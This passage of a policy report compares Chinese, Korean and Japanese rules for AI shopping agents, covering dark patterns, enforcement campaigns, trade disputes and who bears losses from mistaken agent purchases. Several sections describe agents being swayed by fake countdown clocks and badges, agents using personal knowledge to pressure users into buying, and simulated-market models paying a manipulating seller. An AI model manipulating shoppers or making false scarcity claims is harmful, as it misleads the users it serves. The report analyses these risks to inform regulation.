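Article 21-2 of the Korean E-Commerce Act, in force since February 2025, bans a list of misleading designs: showing a first price that leaves out compulsory costs, ticking paid options in advance, making one choice look like the only one, making it hard to cancel, and repeatedly asking shoppers to reverse a decision. A separate provision requires consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription. Countdown clocks are not on the list, so to act against one, the KFTC would have to show that it was false and use the general ban on false information.

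Japan concentrates on the last page before the order. Since June 2022 the Act on Specified Commercial Transactions has required that page to state the quantity, the price, the payment and delivery dates, any deadline for the offer and the terms for cancelling. Shoppers who order because the page misled them on these points can cancel. This gives them a remedy that doesn't depend on a regulator, which the Chinese and Korean design rules don't provide as directly.

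These rules are written for shoppers who read the page themselves. When software reads it instead, some of the designs become less effective and others more effective.

| Design | Effect on a person | Likely effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown clock | Hurries the decision | The agent may take the deadline as fact and stop comparing |
| Preselected paid option | The shopper overlooks it | The agent submits the form with the box still ticked, unless it checks |
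| Fees added at checkout | The shopper pays to avoid starting again | The agent chooses the wrong shop if it compares only the listed prices |
| Bright "accept" button, grey "decline" | Draws the eye | Little, if the agent reads the page's code; perhaps some, if it works from screenshots |

In the imitation-shop experiments described earlier, agents responded to badges and position, so a notice such as "only two left" may well influence them too. An operator could test this by adding a fake countdown clock to half of a set of test pages and comparing how often the agent buys without looking at another shop, with and without the clock.

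Japan's remedy applies to orders that follow steps the seller displays on the customer's screen, so it may not cover an order that an agent sends through an official connection, where no page appears. The right to cancel also depends on a mistake by the shopper. If an agent overlooked a monthly subscription, the shopper had no belief about it that could be mistaken. When a human representative makes a contract, the test under Japanese civil law is whether the representative was mistaken, but software is not legally a representative. Courts could and should extend this rule to software, because otherwise a shop could mislead agents freely as long as their users never saw the page.

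China's April rules require sellers to display automatic renewals and paid add-ons prominently, and to remind the consumer before each renewal payment. The reminder does little good if an agent manages the user's inbox and files it away unseen. But an agent could notice that the user hasn't opened a video service for three months and offer to cancel it, which few people remember to do themselves.

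### Pressure in the agent's own words

When people shop through an AI agent, pressure to buy is most effective in the agent's conversation with them. A countdown clock on a web page looks the same to everyone, but an agent may know, for example, that the user's sister is getting married on Saturday, that he felt underdressed at the last wedding, and that he usually gives in on the second suggestion.

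Article 8 of the 2022 Provisions is the closest rule in the three countries to a limit on pressure to buy. It forbids models that lead users to "addiction or excessive consumption" and requires companies to check their models and results regularly. Unlike Article 21, it has its own penalty, though a small one. The Provisions don't define excessive consumption. Buying a suit for a wedding isn't excessive, even if the user hadn't planned to, and recommenders such as Alibaba's already increase orders by guessing such needs.

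Return rates would be a more useful measure for regulators than spending. Suppose an operator switched off unrequested suggestions for a random tenth of its users. If the other users spent more but returned suggested goods no more often than goods they had requested, the suggestions were probably helpful. If they returned a third of the suggested goods but only a tenth of the requested ones, the agent was persuading people to buy things they didn't want. The operator already has the data, and Article 8's duty to assess results gives regulators some basis for requesting it.

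Operators have a financial reason to let their agents pressure users to buy. Doubao's operator earns a fee on each completed hotel booking, so it can profit when the agent says "this room will probably go tonight", whether or not that is true. Korea's general ban on false information could cover such a claim if it is false. Its ban on repeated requests could also apply to a chat agent, but it exempts requests that the user can silence for a set period, an option an agent could offer in one sentence.

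Japan's law on purchase screens wouldn't cover the remark, because it appears before the final page. The Consumer Contract Act might, since it lets consumers cancel when a business, or an intermediary the business has engaged to arrange contracts, misstates an important matter. A hotel that pays an assistant's operator for each booking has arguably engaged such an intermediary. A shop has not engaged an outside agent that visits uninvited, so a shopper whom that agent hurried into a purchase would have a complaint against the agent's operator but probably no right to cancel the sale.

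## Campaigns, fines and outside pressure on enforcement

A ban on pressuring shoppers does little if a company can afford to ignore it. Under Article 31 of China's 2022 Provisions, regulators can suspend a company's information updates and fine it at most 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one.

If a marketplace's software pushed shoppers into extra purchases that earned it 1 yuan per order on 10 million orders a month, the marketplace would earn back the maximum fine in about seven hours. A suspension would hurt it far more, because sellers presumably could not list new goods. But a suspension would also hurt so many sellers and shoppers that regulators would hesitate to impose one on a company like Taobao. Large Chinese platforms have nevertheless changed their algorithms at the regulator's request.

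### From a campaign to a negative list

Chinese regulators often enforce rules through campaigns, fixed periods in which they tell many companies at once to check themselves against a list of problems, correct what they find and report back. The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that operates together with the CAC, announced a campaign on algorithms with several other authorities on 24 November 2024, and it ran until February 2025. Its targets included repetitive content recommendations and the manipulation of trending topics (Jiang, 2024, *Campaign launched to tackle issue of algorithms*). More than two and a half years after the Provisions took effect, the office said that "several typical problems" remained.

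In January 2026 the CAC followed with a trial negative list of forbidden algorithm practices for lifestyle service platforms. The list covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, online travel and ticketing. On 3 February it told platforms at a meeting to start applying the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reports that representatives of 19 major platforms attended. Local offices then required the large platforms to inspect and correct their own software.

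The CAC published its first results on 8 May, the day China issued the Agent Opinions. TechNode reports that, by the CAC's count, 14 platforms had taken 63 measures and made 139 commitments. The table lists some of these measures and commitments, drawn from TechNode and from Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026).

| Commitment | Who could tell whether the platform kept it |
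|---|---|
| Several platforms: not to assign orders by a worker's gender, age or order history | The platform, or an official with its dispatch records |
| Delivery platforms: wider delivery windows and almost no fines for lateness | Couriers, from their own pay |
| Platforms in general: one price for the same product on identical terms, whatever a user's browsing history, spending or willingness to pay | Shoppers who compare accounts at the same moment, if the platform accepts that the terms were identical |
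| Qunar, a travel site: stronger consent for personalised recommendations, and better record-keeping | Users for the consent screens; only Qunar for the records |
| Meituan, a delivery company: wider consultation with riders, academics and the public | The people it consults |

Couriers gained the clearest benefit, because they can easily notice when a fine disappears from their pay statements. But Xinhua's account of this benefit comes from the authorities, not from couriers.

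The pricing commitment partly repeats the platform pricing rules, which a month earlier had banned hidden price differences based on willingness to pay. But the commitment, as Xinhua describes it, has no exception for differences the platform discloses. A site that openly charged its regular customers more could comply with the April rules and still break the commitment. The consequences would be unclear, because a commitment made in a campaign has no penalty of its own.

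No independent audit of the 139 commitments seems to be public. The best evidence of how well companies kept them is the CAC's criticism that some platforms had corrected only selected problems and some were reluctant to act unless their competitors did. The published reports do not identify these platforms. The CAC promised special inspections "when necessary" and penalties for serious violations.

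### Why companies comply

The remark about competitors helps explain how a campaign can work where a small fine does not. As an invented example, suppose two food-delivery companies both fine couriers for lateness. If only one stops, its deliveries slow down and it loses 8 million yuan a month as customers switch to the other. If both stop together, customers have no faster option, and each company loses only 1 million yuan a month in refunds. A regulatory fine of 100,000 yuan would not persuade either company to stop first, but a regulator that makes both stop on the same date cuts each company's cost of complying to 1 million yuan a month.

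Regulators can also use other laws against companies, which gives companies a reason to accept the remaining cost. In April 2026 SAMR ordered fines and confiscations totalling 3.6 billion yuan from seven e-commerce platforms over food safety, according to CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026), a law firm's summary. That averages more than 500 million yuan each. Officials also fined the companies' legal representatives 19.7 million yuan in total. The fine against Trip.com, which had also made commitments under the negative list, was larger still. A company that expects to deal with the same agencies for years has good reason to cooperate over algorithms even when the penalties under the algorithm rules are small.

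Regulators have probably already used the same method on companies that run shopping agents. On 13 February 2026, ten days after the meeting on the negative list, SAMR summoned seven platform operators, including Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Meituan, over their promotions. CMS thinks the summons may have concerned the AI giveaways before the Lunar New Year, through which many people first tried shopping with Qwen.

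Other explanations for the May commitments are plausible. Delivery companies compete for couriers and might have dropped unpopular fines anyway. Some of the 63 measures may have been planned before January. Nobody has compared the 14 platforms with similar companies outside the campaign, so its effect is hard to measure.

### The case for campaigns and the case against

Campaigns are quick and flexible. About three months passed between the February meeting and the published results, whereas the KFTC's case against Naver, decided in 2020, was still before the courts in 2026. The CAC could list a harmful practice without proving that it broke a particular article, and could revise a trial list more easily than a regulation. Some of the changes, such as wider delivery windows, are matters of degree that would be hard to write into law.

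Campaigns are fast partly because they skip formal, published decisions. When SAMR fined Trip.com, it set out the company's conduct and the size of the fine, so other companies could learn where the limits lay. After a campaign, regulators publish totals, and outsiders can't see which algorithm was at fault, what the company changed or whether the regulator rejected any proposals. A company that thinks a demand is wrong has no formal decision to challenge, and may give up something useful to avoid trouble. For example, a platform that has promised to ignore purchasing power might stop sending larger coupons to people with little money.

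Critics can also argue that the gains fade once officials turn to something else. The evidence for this is thin, because neither campaign seems to have published before-and-after measurements, but the incentive is clear. If fining couriers for lateness speeds up deliveries, each company gains by quietly bringing the fines back while its rivals do not. Couriers would notice the fines, but probably nobody outside the company would notice if a platform went back to favouring younger drivers when it assigned orders.

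The CAC could fix much of this without giving up speed. It could publish each company's commitments with dates, then recheck a random few every six months without warning. Random checks take few resources, and companies wouldn't know when to expect one. They would also suit shopping agents, since officials can send an agent test requests without visiting the company's offices.

### Korea: large fines and a contested bill

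South Korea relies much more on formal decisions. The KFTC investigates one company, issues a reasoned order with a fine, and usually defends it in court. In the Naver and Coupang ranking cases, this process made public exactly what the KFTC alleged, but years of litigation have not settled whether all of it was unlawful.

Other Korean agencies fine platforms too. In June 2026 Coupang received a record penalty of 625 billion won, about $403 million, over a data breach that affected millions of customers (Kim, 2026, *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang*). That is almost four times the KFTC's fine over the company's search rankings.

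Large fines do not guarantee cooperation. Coupang refused a KFTC on-site inspection because it had received no advance notice, and asked the Seoul High Court to suspend the inspection order. The court rejected the request in September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*). Advance notice would make a software inspection less useful, since a company can change settings and delete messages in minutes.

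Edaily's *쿠팡 현장조사 거부에…'온플법' 재논의 급물살* (2026) reports that the refusal revived interest in a stalled bill on online platforms. Earlier, in December 2023, the KFTC proposed naming dominant platforms in advance and restricting them, much as the European Union does. It dropped that plan in September 2024 and turned to amending existing competition law, according to a document on the US Trade Representative's website.

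The current proposals deal mainly with how platforms treat their sellers. According to CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft*, supporters often cite the collapse of the marketplaces TMON and WeMakePrice, which could not pay what they owed. The collapse affected 56,000 sellers and 470,000 buyers, with estimated losses of 1.5 trillion won. Shorter payment deadlines would have limited such losses. In *온플법 다시 입법 압박*, 류 (2026) reports platforms' reply that existing competition law can already deal with unfair treatment of sellers. Neither the deadlines nor a cap on fees, which legislators have considered removing, would show a shopper why an agent chose one kettle over another.

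By November the government and the ruling party had shifted to a plan to amend a different law, the Win-Win Cooperation Act, which governs relations between large and small companies. 변 (2026), in *정부·국회, 온플법 건너뛰고 상생협력법 개정 추진하나*, interprets the change as an attempt to avoid trade friction with the United States. The amendment would let the ministry for small businesses investigate platforms' fees and payment deadlines and decide whether their conduct was unfair. Platform companies have called it a second platform law, and it would give them another regulator alongside the KFTC.

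Either bill could now move faster than its predecessors, because in August 2026 the National Assembly voted 153 to 81 to cut the maximum review period for fast-tracked bills from 330 days to 90 (라, 2026, *'패스트트랙 단축법' 본회의 통과*). The change does not address the diplomatic delay.

### Objections from the United States

Coupang does most of its business in Korea, but its headquarters are in Seattle and its shares trade in the United States. On 22 January 2026 two American investors in the company, Greenoaks and Altimeter, asked the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate Korea under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign policies. Their *Section 301 Petition* (2026) accuses the Korean government of "unreasonable and discriminatory" treatment of Coupang. The investors also gave notice of an arbitration claim under the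 US–Korea free trade agreement, starting a 90-day cooling-off period, according to Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026).

USTR had 45 days to consider opening an investigation. The investors withdrew the petition on 9 March, just as that period ended. According to Financial News (2026), they said USTR planned a broader investigation, which a petition about one company would duplicate. Their arbitration claim continued.

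Two days later USTR opened a broad Section 301 investigation, but into excess manufacturing capacity. The resulting tariff plan for Korea, announced in November, leaves out both Coupang and platform regulation, according to 김's *美 관세안서 쿠팡 빠졌지만…디지털 규제 301조 조사 불씨 여전* (2026). Edaily's *15% 관세 합의했는데 또 압박…美 ‘301조 카드’에 靑 고심* (2026) reports that a separate investigation into Korea's digital rules was still only a possibility on 6 December 2026.

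Political pressure continued without a petition. A July report by the House Judiciary Committee counted 40 investigations of Coupang involving 11 Korean agencies, according to *Coupang在南韓遭罰逾9億美元 美眾院調查控差別對待* (方, 2026), which puts the company's Korean fines for 2026 at about $924 million. Korea's foreign ministry replied that the committee had relied on Coupang's side of the story, and denied any discrimination. In November the White House said that fining Coupang broke a Korean promise to treat American companies fairly.

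*South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case for bias, based on a compilation of the KFTC's fines from 2016 to 2025. The average fine on an American company was 21 times the average on a Korean one. Cases about abuse of dominance made up 87% of the total for American companies, and without them the ratio falls to three.

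Averages like these can't separate the effect of nationality from that of size. The KFTC bases most fines on the sales that a violation affected, so a company with larger sales pays more for the same conduct. Foreign firms' share of the fines was also 8 percentage points above their share of all corporate sales in Korea, which partly accounts for size. But competition cases concern the few markets where one company is very strong, and foreign firms' share of the whole economy is a poor indicator of their strength in those markets. A fairer test would compare Korean and American companies that did the same thing, by fines as a percentage of affected sales.

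Naver and Coupang are the closest comparison. The KFTC fined Coupang about six times as much as Naver over rankings, but it also accused Coupang of more direct manipulation, and Coupang sells many of the goods itself, which probably increases the affected sales. These differences may explain the gap, and two cases are too few to show whether outside pressure affected the fines.

The KFTC's chairman, Ju Biung-ghi, rejected the accusation of bias in January 2026. He said the platform law would also apply to Naver and several other domestic companies, and would act after misconduct instead of naming companies in advance. The Korea Times' *Online platform law doesn't 'target' US tech firms, antitrust chief says* quotes him as calling Korean economic penalties "relatively mild" compared with those in other developed countries. Nicastro and colleagues call the same kind of law advance regulation,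 because it would apply to platforms above a revenue threshold, with fines of up to 10% of sales. Both descriptions can be right, since a law can define in advance which companies it covers and still penalize them only after misconduct.

American pressure has not stopped individual cases, since the record privacy fine and the fight over the inspection both came after the petition. It does seem to have influenced legislation, if 변 is right about why the government changed bills. That could affect agents, because Dots and Muse belong to American companies and a Korean law on outside agents would bring the same complaint even if its wording were neutral. Such a law would be easier to defend if it clearly covered the Korean agents that SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are preparing, which will also be outside agents whenever they buy from another company's mall.

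### An agent maker with no local business

Most of these methods depend on the company having something to lose. Suppose a company outside China, Korea and Japan offers a shopping agent through its website, and people in those countries use it to buy from local shops. The company runs no marketplace, holds no local licence and has no office in any of the three countries.

| Method | What makes it work on a large platform | Effect on this company |
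|---|---|---|
| Fine under the 2022 Provisions | Local assets and staff | Probably covered, but the fine would be hard to collect |
| Chinese campaign | Years of other dealings with the same agencies | Little reason to take part |
| Fine for abuse of dominance | Market power and large local sales | Unlikely to qualify |
| KFTC inspection | Korean offices that hold records | No premises to inspect |
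| Korean domestic representative | Sales or users above a threshold | None at first if the company is small |
| METI's yearly evaluation in Japan | A place on METI's list | Not on the list |

The 2022 Provisions apply to services provided within mainland China, which arguably include foreign websites with Chinese users. The CAC could order a foreign company to correct a fault, but if the company ignored the order, the CAC's practical sanction would be to block the site. An agent with a missing label would then face the same penalty as one that cheated its users.

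China has shown that it can act against a company that has moved abroad. Manus, a start-up known for its general-purpose AI agent, moved its headquarters and key employees to Singapore in 2025 and blocked access to its product in China. According to CMS, China's state planning agency prohibited a foreign company from buying Manus on 27 April 2026 and told all parties to withdraw from the deal. But Manus had developed in China, and Beijing has much less leverage over a company founded in California with no Chinese staff or investors. The decision also concerned ownership, not how the agent treated its users.

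Korea's new representative rule gives the KFTC a local contact, but an agent with 300,000 Korean users and modest sales would fall below both of the rule's size thresholds. The rule would then apply only after a serious breach, so the KFTC would have to handle the first one without a local contact. Even when a company has a representative, that representative has no obvious access to the logs that would show why the agent chose a product.

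For a small agent maker, opening an office in Seoul therefore brings inspections that a rival abroad avoids. Regulators could reduce the rival's advantage by acting on companies its agent depends on. The CAC has removed apps from stores for missing AI labels, and a similar request to Apple or Google would work on any agent that people install from their stores. An agent that runs on a website needs no app store, but it still needs a way to pay and shops that accept its orders.

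## Who authorises a purchase and who pays for mistakes

An agent that buys things has to make contracts with shops and send payment instructions. Recommendation law covers neither step, because it was written for cases where a person reads a list of recommendations and then decides. If that person buys a bad kettle, the company that ranked it rarely owes anything, since the shopper chose it.

Article 17 of China's 2022 Provisions comes closest to dealing with losses, but its clause on legal liability doesn't specify how much a provider owes or for what. A court would have to turn to contract and consumer law. Those laws are also often written for human buyers. Article 55 of the E-Commerce Law, for example, requires users to check the amount and the payee before they send a payment instruction, but nobody does this when an agent pays without asking.

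A simple agent has already caused problems for users in Japan. 工藤 (2025), in *デジタル・AIと消費者問題*, told the government's Consumer Commission about a service that books restaurants by telephone. The user picks a restaurant, a date and a party size in an app, and an AI voice makes the call. Some users saw "booking complete" in the app, arrived on the day, and found that the restaurant knew nothing about the booking. The restaurant had not agreed to a booking, and the operator could say that it had only offered to make a call.

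### China's three kinds of decision

Item 6 of the Agent Opinions, which Geopolitechs translates in full, separates decisions that only the user may take, decisions the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take alone. Users must keep the right to know what the agent does and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over it, and the agent must stay within what they authorised.

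The Opinions do not sort shopping decisions into these groups. Some are easy to place. The agent can compare offers on its own, paying should need authorisation, and only the user should be able to raise the agent's spending limit. It is harder to place decisions such as reordering the same detergent every month or accepting a substitute when the chosen brand has sold out.

"Ultimate" authority is also ambiguous. It could mean a right to veto a purchase before the agent acts or to undo it afterwards. The difference is small for a duvet cover that the shop will take back. But a right to undo the purchase is useless for a non-refundable hotel room, so the Opinions protect the user there only if they require a veto.

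The Opinions are policy guidance and create no penalties, though some commentary calls them binding, an easy mistake given the firm wording of item 6. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "guidelines". In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes them as a measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. The Opinions are therefore meant to spread agents as well as restrain them.

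The CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued the Opinions, but SAMR, which enforces consumer law, and the People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, which supervises payments, did not sign. In item 13, the three agencies ask agent companies to define each side's rights and responsibilities in fair user agreements, which leaves the division of losses largely to the operator's own terms. The CAC could still run a campaign, like the one on the negative list, to press large operators to adopt item 6, and that would probably achieve more than the text alone.

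### "Know your agent" checks

On 24 August 2026, China's state-backed payment association issued a convention on payments by AI agents, under the guidance of the People's Bank of China. According to Caixin's *China Pioneers 'Know Your Agent' Rules for AI Payments* (2026), these are China's first industry guidelines on the subject. The convention aims to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions and introduces a "know your agent" mechanism.

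The name copies "know your customer", the identity checks that banks make before opening an account. An agent would need checking at two points. When an operator first connects its agent to a payment network, the payment company can verify who runs it. When an order arrives, the company has to verify that the message came from that agent and that the user allowed a payment of this size to this kind of seller. A check at connection alone would miss an impostor using a known agent's name, or a genuine agent that had exceeded its instructions.

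Other payment companies are working on the first of these checks. Ant International (2026), which runs the Alipay+ wallet network, announced in September that it had begun work with Visa and Mastercard on a shared way to admit and identify agents. Each network would keep its own verification and make its own payment decisions. The designers of AP2, a protocol for agent payments, say such work is necessary because payment systems are designed for a person to start the transaction on a trusted screen. These systems have no secure way to confirm that an agent is genuine or has authority, which leaves it unclear who is liable.

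An industry convention can't change a customer's legal rights. The PBOC seems to regard this one as a first step. Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reports that within days the bank was urging the financial sector to agree on unified rules and standards, to reduce risk and stop the market from fragmenting.

The older payment rules offer some help. Under the State Council's *非银行支付机构监督管理条例* (2023), companies such as Alipay move money on electronic instructions from the payer or payee. The PBOC's *电子支付指引（第一号）* (2005), written for banks, defined an electronic payment as one that customers order directly or authorise "another person" to order. An AI agent is not a person, so on the simplest reading, a user who pays through one gives the order directly.

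Article 57 of China's E-Commerce Law makes the payment company bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the user was at fault. If a user sets a limit of 200 yuan and the agent pays 260, the payment is arguably unauthorised, so the payment company has good reason to check limits before it sends the money. If the agent pays 180 yuan for the wrong product, it has stayed within the limit, and the user will struggle to recover anything from the payment company. "Know your agent" checks could stop the 260-yuan payment but would not catch the wrong product.

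### Japan's guidance on civil liability

METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, published on 9 April 2026, explains how existing Japanese law applies when AI causes harm. It deals mainly with tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract, and it leaves final decisions to the courts. It does not cover the loss a business suffers when AI fails to perform as the supplier agreed, because that depends on their contract. A shopper's claim against an agent's operator would likewise depend heavily on the terms of service.

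None of METI's seven hypothetical cases involves an agent ordering the wrong thing. The closest concerns a company that sells online courses and uses an AI agent for customer support. A customer asks whether a public subsidy covers a course. The company's own records show that it does not, but the agent finds general information on the web, answers yes and encourages the customer to buy. The customer enrols and then learns that there is no subsidy.

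The company's liability depends on how far it could reasonably hand the task to the AI. METI calls an AI "dependable/substitutive" if there is a real need to entrust the work to it and the whole process performs at least as well as a reasonable person. The company must then build and run that process with care, for example by sending difficult questions to staff and warning customers that an AI is answering. If the AI is only good enough to assist, employees have to check its answers, and the company is responsible when they don't. Either way, following the government's voluntary AI guidelines for business lowers the chance that a court will find negligence. The ministries' March update, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), addresses the new risks from agents.

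The agent in METI's example works for the seller. If LY's agent on Yahoo! Shopping told a customer that a double duvet cover would fit a single bed, LY would be in much the same position as the course company. But if an outside agent misreads an accurate listing, the shopper can blame only the agent's operator, because the shop described its product correctly.

METI's guidance doesn't settle whether the shopper has to pay for the duvet cover. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese body that promotes the digital economy, notes that an AI agent has no legal standing of its own and is not an agent in the Civil Code's sense, so liability must fall on its developer, provider or user. *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026), from the law firm Kitahama Partners, adds that there is no established view on whether a contract that an AI agent makes without authorisation binds the user. In *デジタル・AI環境における消費者の意思決定と消費者法の課題*,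 the law professor 丸山 (2026) raised with a Consumer Commission panel in August the wider question of whether agents cause harms that consumer law was not written for.

### Korea's guidelines, due by the end of 2026

The Korean government plans to issue guidelines on AI agents before the year ends. Around the start of December, it met OpenAI, Google, Naver, Kakao, the three mobile carriers and Pickle, which makes an agent that phones businesses. *AI agents bring convenience to consumers, headaches to businesses, government* (Nam, 2026) quotes a participant on the main issues: how far an agent may act for its user, how to cancel a transaction made in error, who is liable for damages, and how to share personal data with third parties.

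A single purchase can raise several of these questions at once. If a user asks for a duvet cover by Friday, the agent may have to decide whether that request authorises paying 5,000 won for express delivery. The shop needs the user's address but not the reason for the deadline. If the parcel comes late, someone has to cancel the order, and the shop may not know whether it can accept a cancellation from the agent.

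The Korea Consumer Agency, which resolves disputes between shoppers and businesses, will not tell an AI agent whether a case exists, what stage it has reached or what the other side has argued, even if the agent supplies personal information and claims to have the user's permission. The agency is protecting confidential files, and it has no obvious way to check such a claim over the telephone. But a shopper whose agent bought the wrong thing will have to pursue the complaint personally, which is harder for people who use agents because of a disability. 工藤 lists better access for people with hearing impairments among the benefits of telephone agents.

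The government also has an interest as the sponsor of an AI agent. *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year* (Han, 2026) reports that the free assistant from the national AI programme described earlier is due to launch in 2026, which is about when the rules are due. Guidelines can't change the Korean Civil Act, but the government could give them practical force by making compliance a condition of its support for the assistant.

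### One wrong duvet cover

Suppose a user asks an agent for a white single duvet cover and lets it spend up to 200 yuan (about 40,000 won or 4,000 yen) without checking first. The agent misreads a size chart and buys a double for 180 yuan. The shop's page was accurate, and the shop delivers what the agent ordered.

In China, an AI agent's order probably binds the user, because Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law gives legal effect to contracts that a party makes through an automated system. The consumer protection law largely solves the problem of mistaken purchases by letting shoppers return most goods bought online within seven days of delivery without giving a reason, as long as the goods are intact. The user normally pays the return postage.

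Korea reaches nearly the same result. Its framework law on electronic documents treats a message sent automatically by a program as coming from the person the program acts for. The Korean E-Commerce Act gives consumers seven days to withdraw, and those who change their minds pay for return shipping.

Japanese law gives online shoppers eight days to return goods only when the shop has displayed no returns policy of its own, so a shop that clearly states "no returns" can usually keep the money. The user would then have to argue that the order was a mistake.

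According to METI's *電子商取引及び情報財取引等に関する準則* (2025), Japanese law lets a consumer who types 11 instead of 1 cancel even after gross carelessness, unless the seller asked for confirmation or the consumer chose to do without it. The rule covers orders a consumer places by following the seller's on-screen steps. If the agent clicked through a confirmation page the user never saw, the shop will say that it asked for confirmation, and a court that treats the agent's clicks as the user's own would probably agree. The ordinary rule on mistakes would then apply. It lets people cancel over an important mistake unless they were grossly negligent. Trusting a well-known agent to buy a duvet cover hardly seems grossly negligent, so the user might well win, but few people would go to court over 3,600 yen.

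| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order bind the user? | Probably | Probably | No settled view |
| Who can cancel? | The user, within seven days of delivery | The user, within seven days of delivery | The user, if the shop's policy allows returns or it displays none; otherwise only by proving a mistake |
| Likely loss to the user | Return postage, perhaps 12 yuan | Return postage, perhaps 3,000 won | Return postage, or the full 3,600 yen |
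| Record that matters most | Delivery date | Delivery date | The shop's returns policy, then the user's instruction |

The agent's operator does not appear in the table because the user would need a separate claim against it. A court might treat the operator as someone who has agreed to handle another person's affairs. Under Article 929 of China's Civil Code, someone who does this unpaid is liable only for intent or gross negligence, or for exceeding their authority. Under the Japanese and Korean codes, even an unpaid helper must take ordinary care. Most agents are free to use, so a Chinese operator could argue for the lower standard, but the user could reply that an operator earning commission on each sale is being paid. In every country the operator will probably point to terms of service that limit its liability, and consumer law restricts such terms.

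This claim matters more when the user can't send the purchase back. If the agent had booked a non-refundable 400-yuan hotel room for the wrong night, China's seven-day right would not apply, because it covers goods, not services. Korea's right also covers services, but not once the passage of time has made them hard to resell, so it would help only if the booked date were some way off. A Japanese user would again depend on the hotel's terms or the law on mistakes. The hotel did nothing wrong, so it would be fairest for the operator to pay.

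### What the user would have to show

To recover the 400 yuan, the user needs to prove what they asked for. The hotel has a record of the agent's Saturday booking and the payment company has the amount and time, but only the conversation, which the operator holds, can show that the user asked for Sunday. Proving this is easy if the user wrote "Sunday" in a chat that is still on their phone, but much harder if they said "the usual night" and the agent relied on its own notes.

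METI recognises that in Japan the person harmed must normally prove negligence, while AI companies hold most of the relevant material. A court can order a company to produce documents, and if the company refuses, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain. The company can resist by claiming trade secrets. METI also discusses presuming negligence, as Japanese courts have done in medical lawsuits, but only in exceptional cases such as harm to life and body, so a wrongly booked hotel room is unlikely to qualify.

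The Agent Opinions propose to "explore" verifiable and traceable records of what agents do in "key application scenarios", which may not include shopping. A receipt would serve most of the same purposes. At the moment of purchase, the operator could send the user a message showing the request beside the order: "You asked for Sunday 14 June. I booked Sunday 14 June, 400 yuan, no refund." The user could spot an error while it was still easy to fix, and would have a copy if the operator later lost its logs. Any copy for the shop should leave out the user's spending limit.

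### Confirming each purchase or giving standing permission

An agent can ask the user to approve every purchase. With Alipay's AI Pay, the user states a need, confirms the order and authorises the payment, according to BNE Intellinews' *China’s Alipay Launches AI Pay for Autonomous Agents*. An agent can also have standing permission to buy within limits the user sets once. In *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*, Alipay+ offers wallet companies a service that needs no manual confirmation "for every small transaction".

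Confirmation helps only if people read what they approve. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets 3 orders in 100 wrong. A careful user catches 80% of the errors, while one who taps "yes" out of habit catches 20%. Reading the request properly takes half a minute, which the user values at 1 yuan. Whether confirmation is worthwhile depends on quantities like these.

| Order | Cost of a mistake | Average saving per request, careful user | Average saving per request, habitual "yes" |
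|---|---|---|---|
| Duvet cover, returnable | 12 yuan | 0.29 yuan | 0.07 yuan |
| Duvet cover, no returns | 180 yuan | 4.32 yuan | 1.08 yuan |
| Hotel room, non-refundable | 400 yuan | 9.60 yuan | 2.40 yuan |

Asking about the hotel room is clearly worthwhile, but asking about the returnable duvet cover wastes the user's time. And if twenty requests a month about detergent and batteries lead a careful user to approve purchases out of habit, the check on the hotel room loses three-quarters of its value. An agent should therefore ask when a mistake would be expensive to undo, which is a better test than price alone. It should also ask more often in Japan, where shops can refuse returns, than in China or Korea.

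Operators have a different reason to ask for confirmation every time. A user who taps "confirm" will find it hard to argue that the agent acted without authority, so each request moves some of the risk from the company to the user, whether or not the user read it. One remedy is to count a confirmation only for the details the user could clearly see. If the screen showed "white duvet cover, 180 yuan" and no size, the user has not approved a double-size cover. METI already takes a similar view of online shops, where a confirmation step may not count if the order details appear far from the button.

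Standing permission avoids these pointless requests but makes some failures larger. An agent limited to 200 yuan per purchase could still make thirty purchases a month and spend 6,000 yuan, so a user needs a monthly cap as well. Standing permission also means the user no longer checks each purchase, when they might have noticed a trick. In the simulated market described earlier, some models sent all their payments to a business that manipulated them. With standing permission, that could happen with real money until the spending reached the cap.

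The user should also have to choose this arrangement deliberately. In its 2020 reply to comments on its e-commerce guidelines, METI declined a commenter's request to state that pressing a "buy without confirmation" button, placed beside the ordinary one, always counts as giving up the confirmation step. The ministry said that it depends on the facts and that consumers must make an active choice of their own. By the same reasoning, an operator that switches on automatic buying by default, or refuses to serve anyone who leaves it off, should not be able to treat the setting as permission.

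A short cancellation period would give users much of the benefit of both approaches. The agent could place the order, send the receipt and let the user cancel free of charge for an hour. Alipay already lets users of AI Pay change or cancel an order with a single command. People would need to act only when something had gone wrong. Those who ignored the receipt would still pay for the mistake, and sellers would have to hold the goods in the meantime. Holding a duvet cover for an hour is little trouble for a seller, but a hotel with one room left might lose another guest, so it would be better for the agent to ask before booking the room.

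## Platforms that block outside agents

An outside agent can buy only from shops that let it in. In late 2026 some of the largest platforms in South Korea and China blocked these agents, while several smaller ones made agreements with agent companies. Most of the platforms that block agents cite security or customer protection, but they also stand to lose advertising income and customer data if they let agents in.

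### Korea: Pickle, Coupang and Naver

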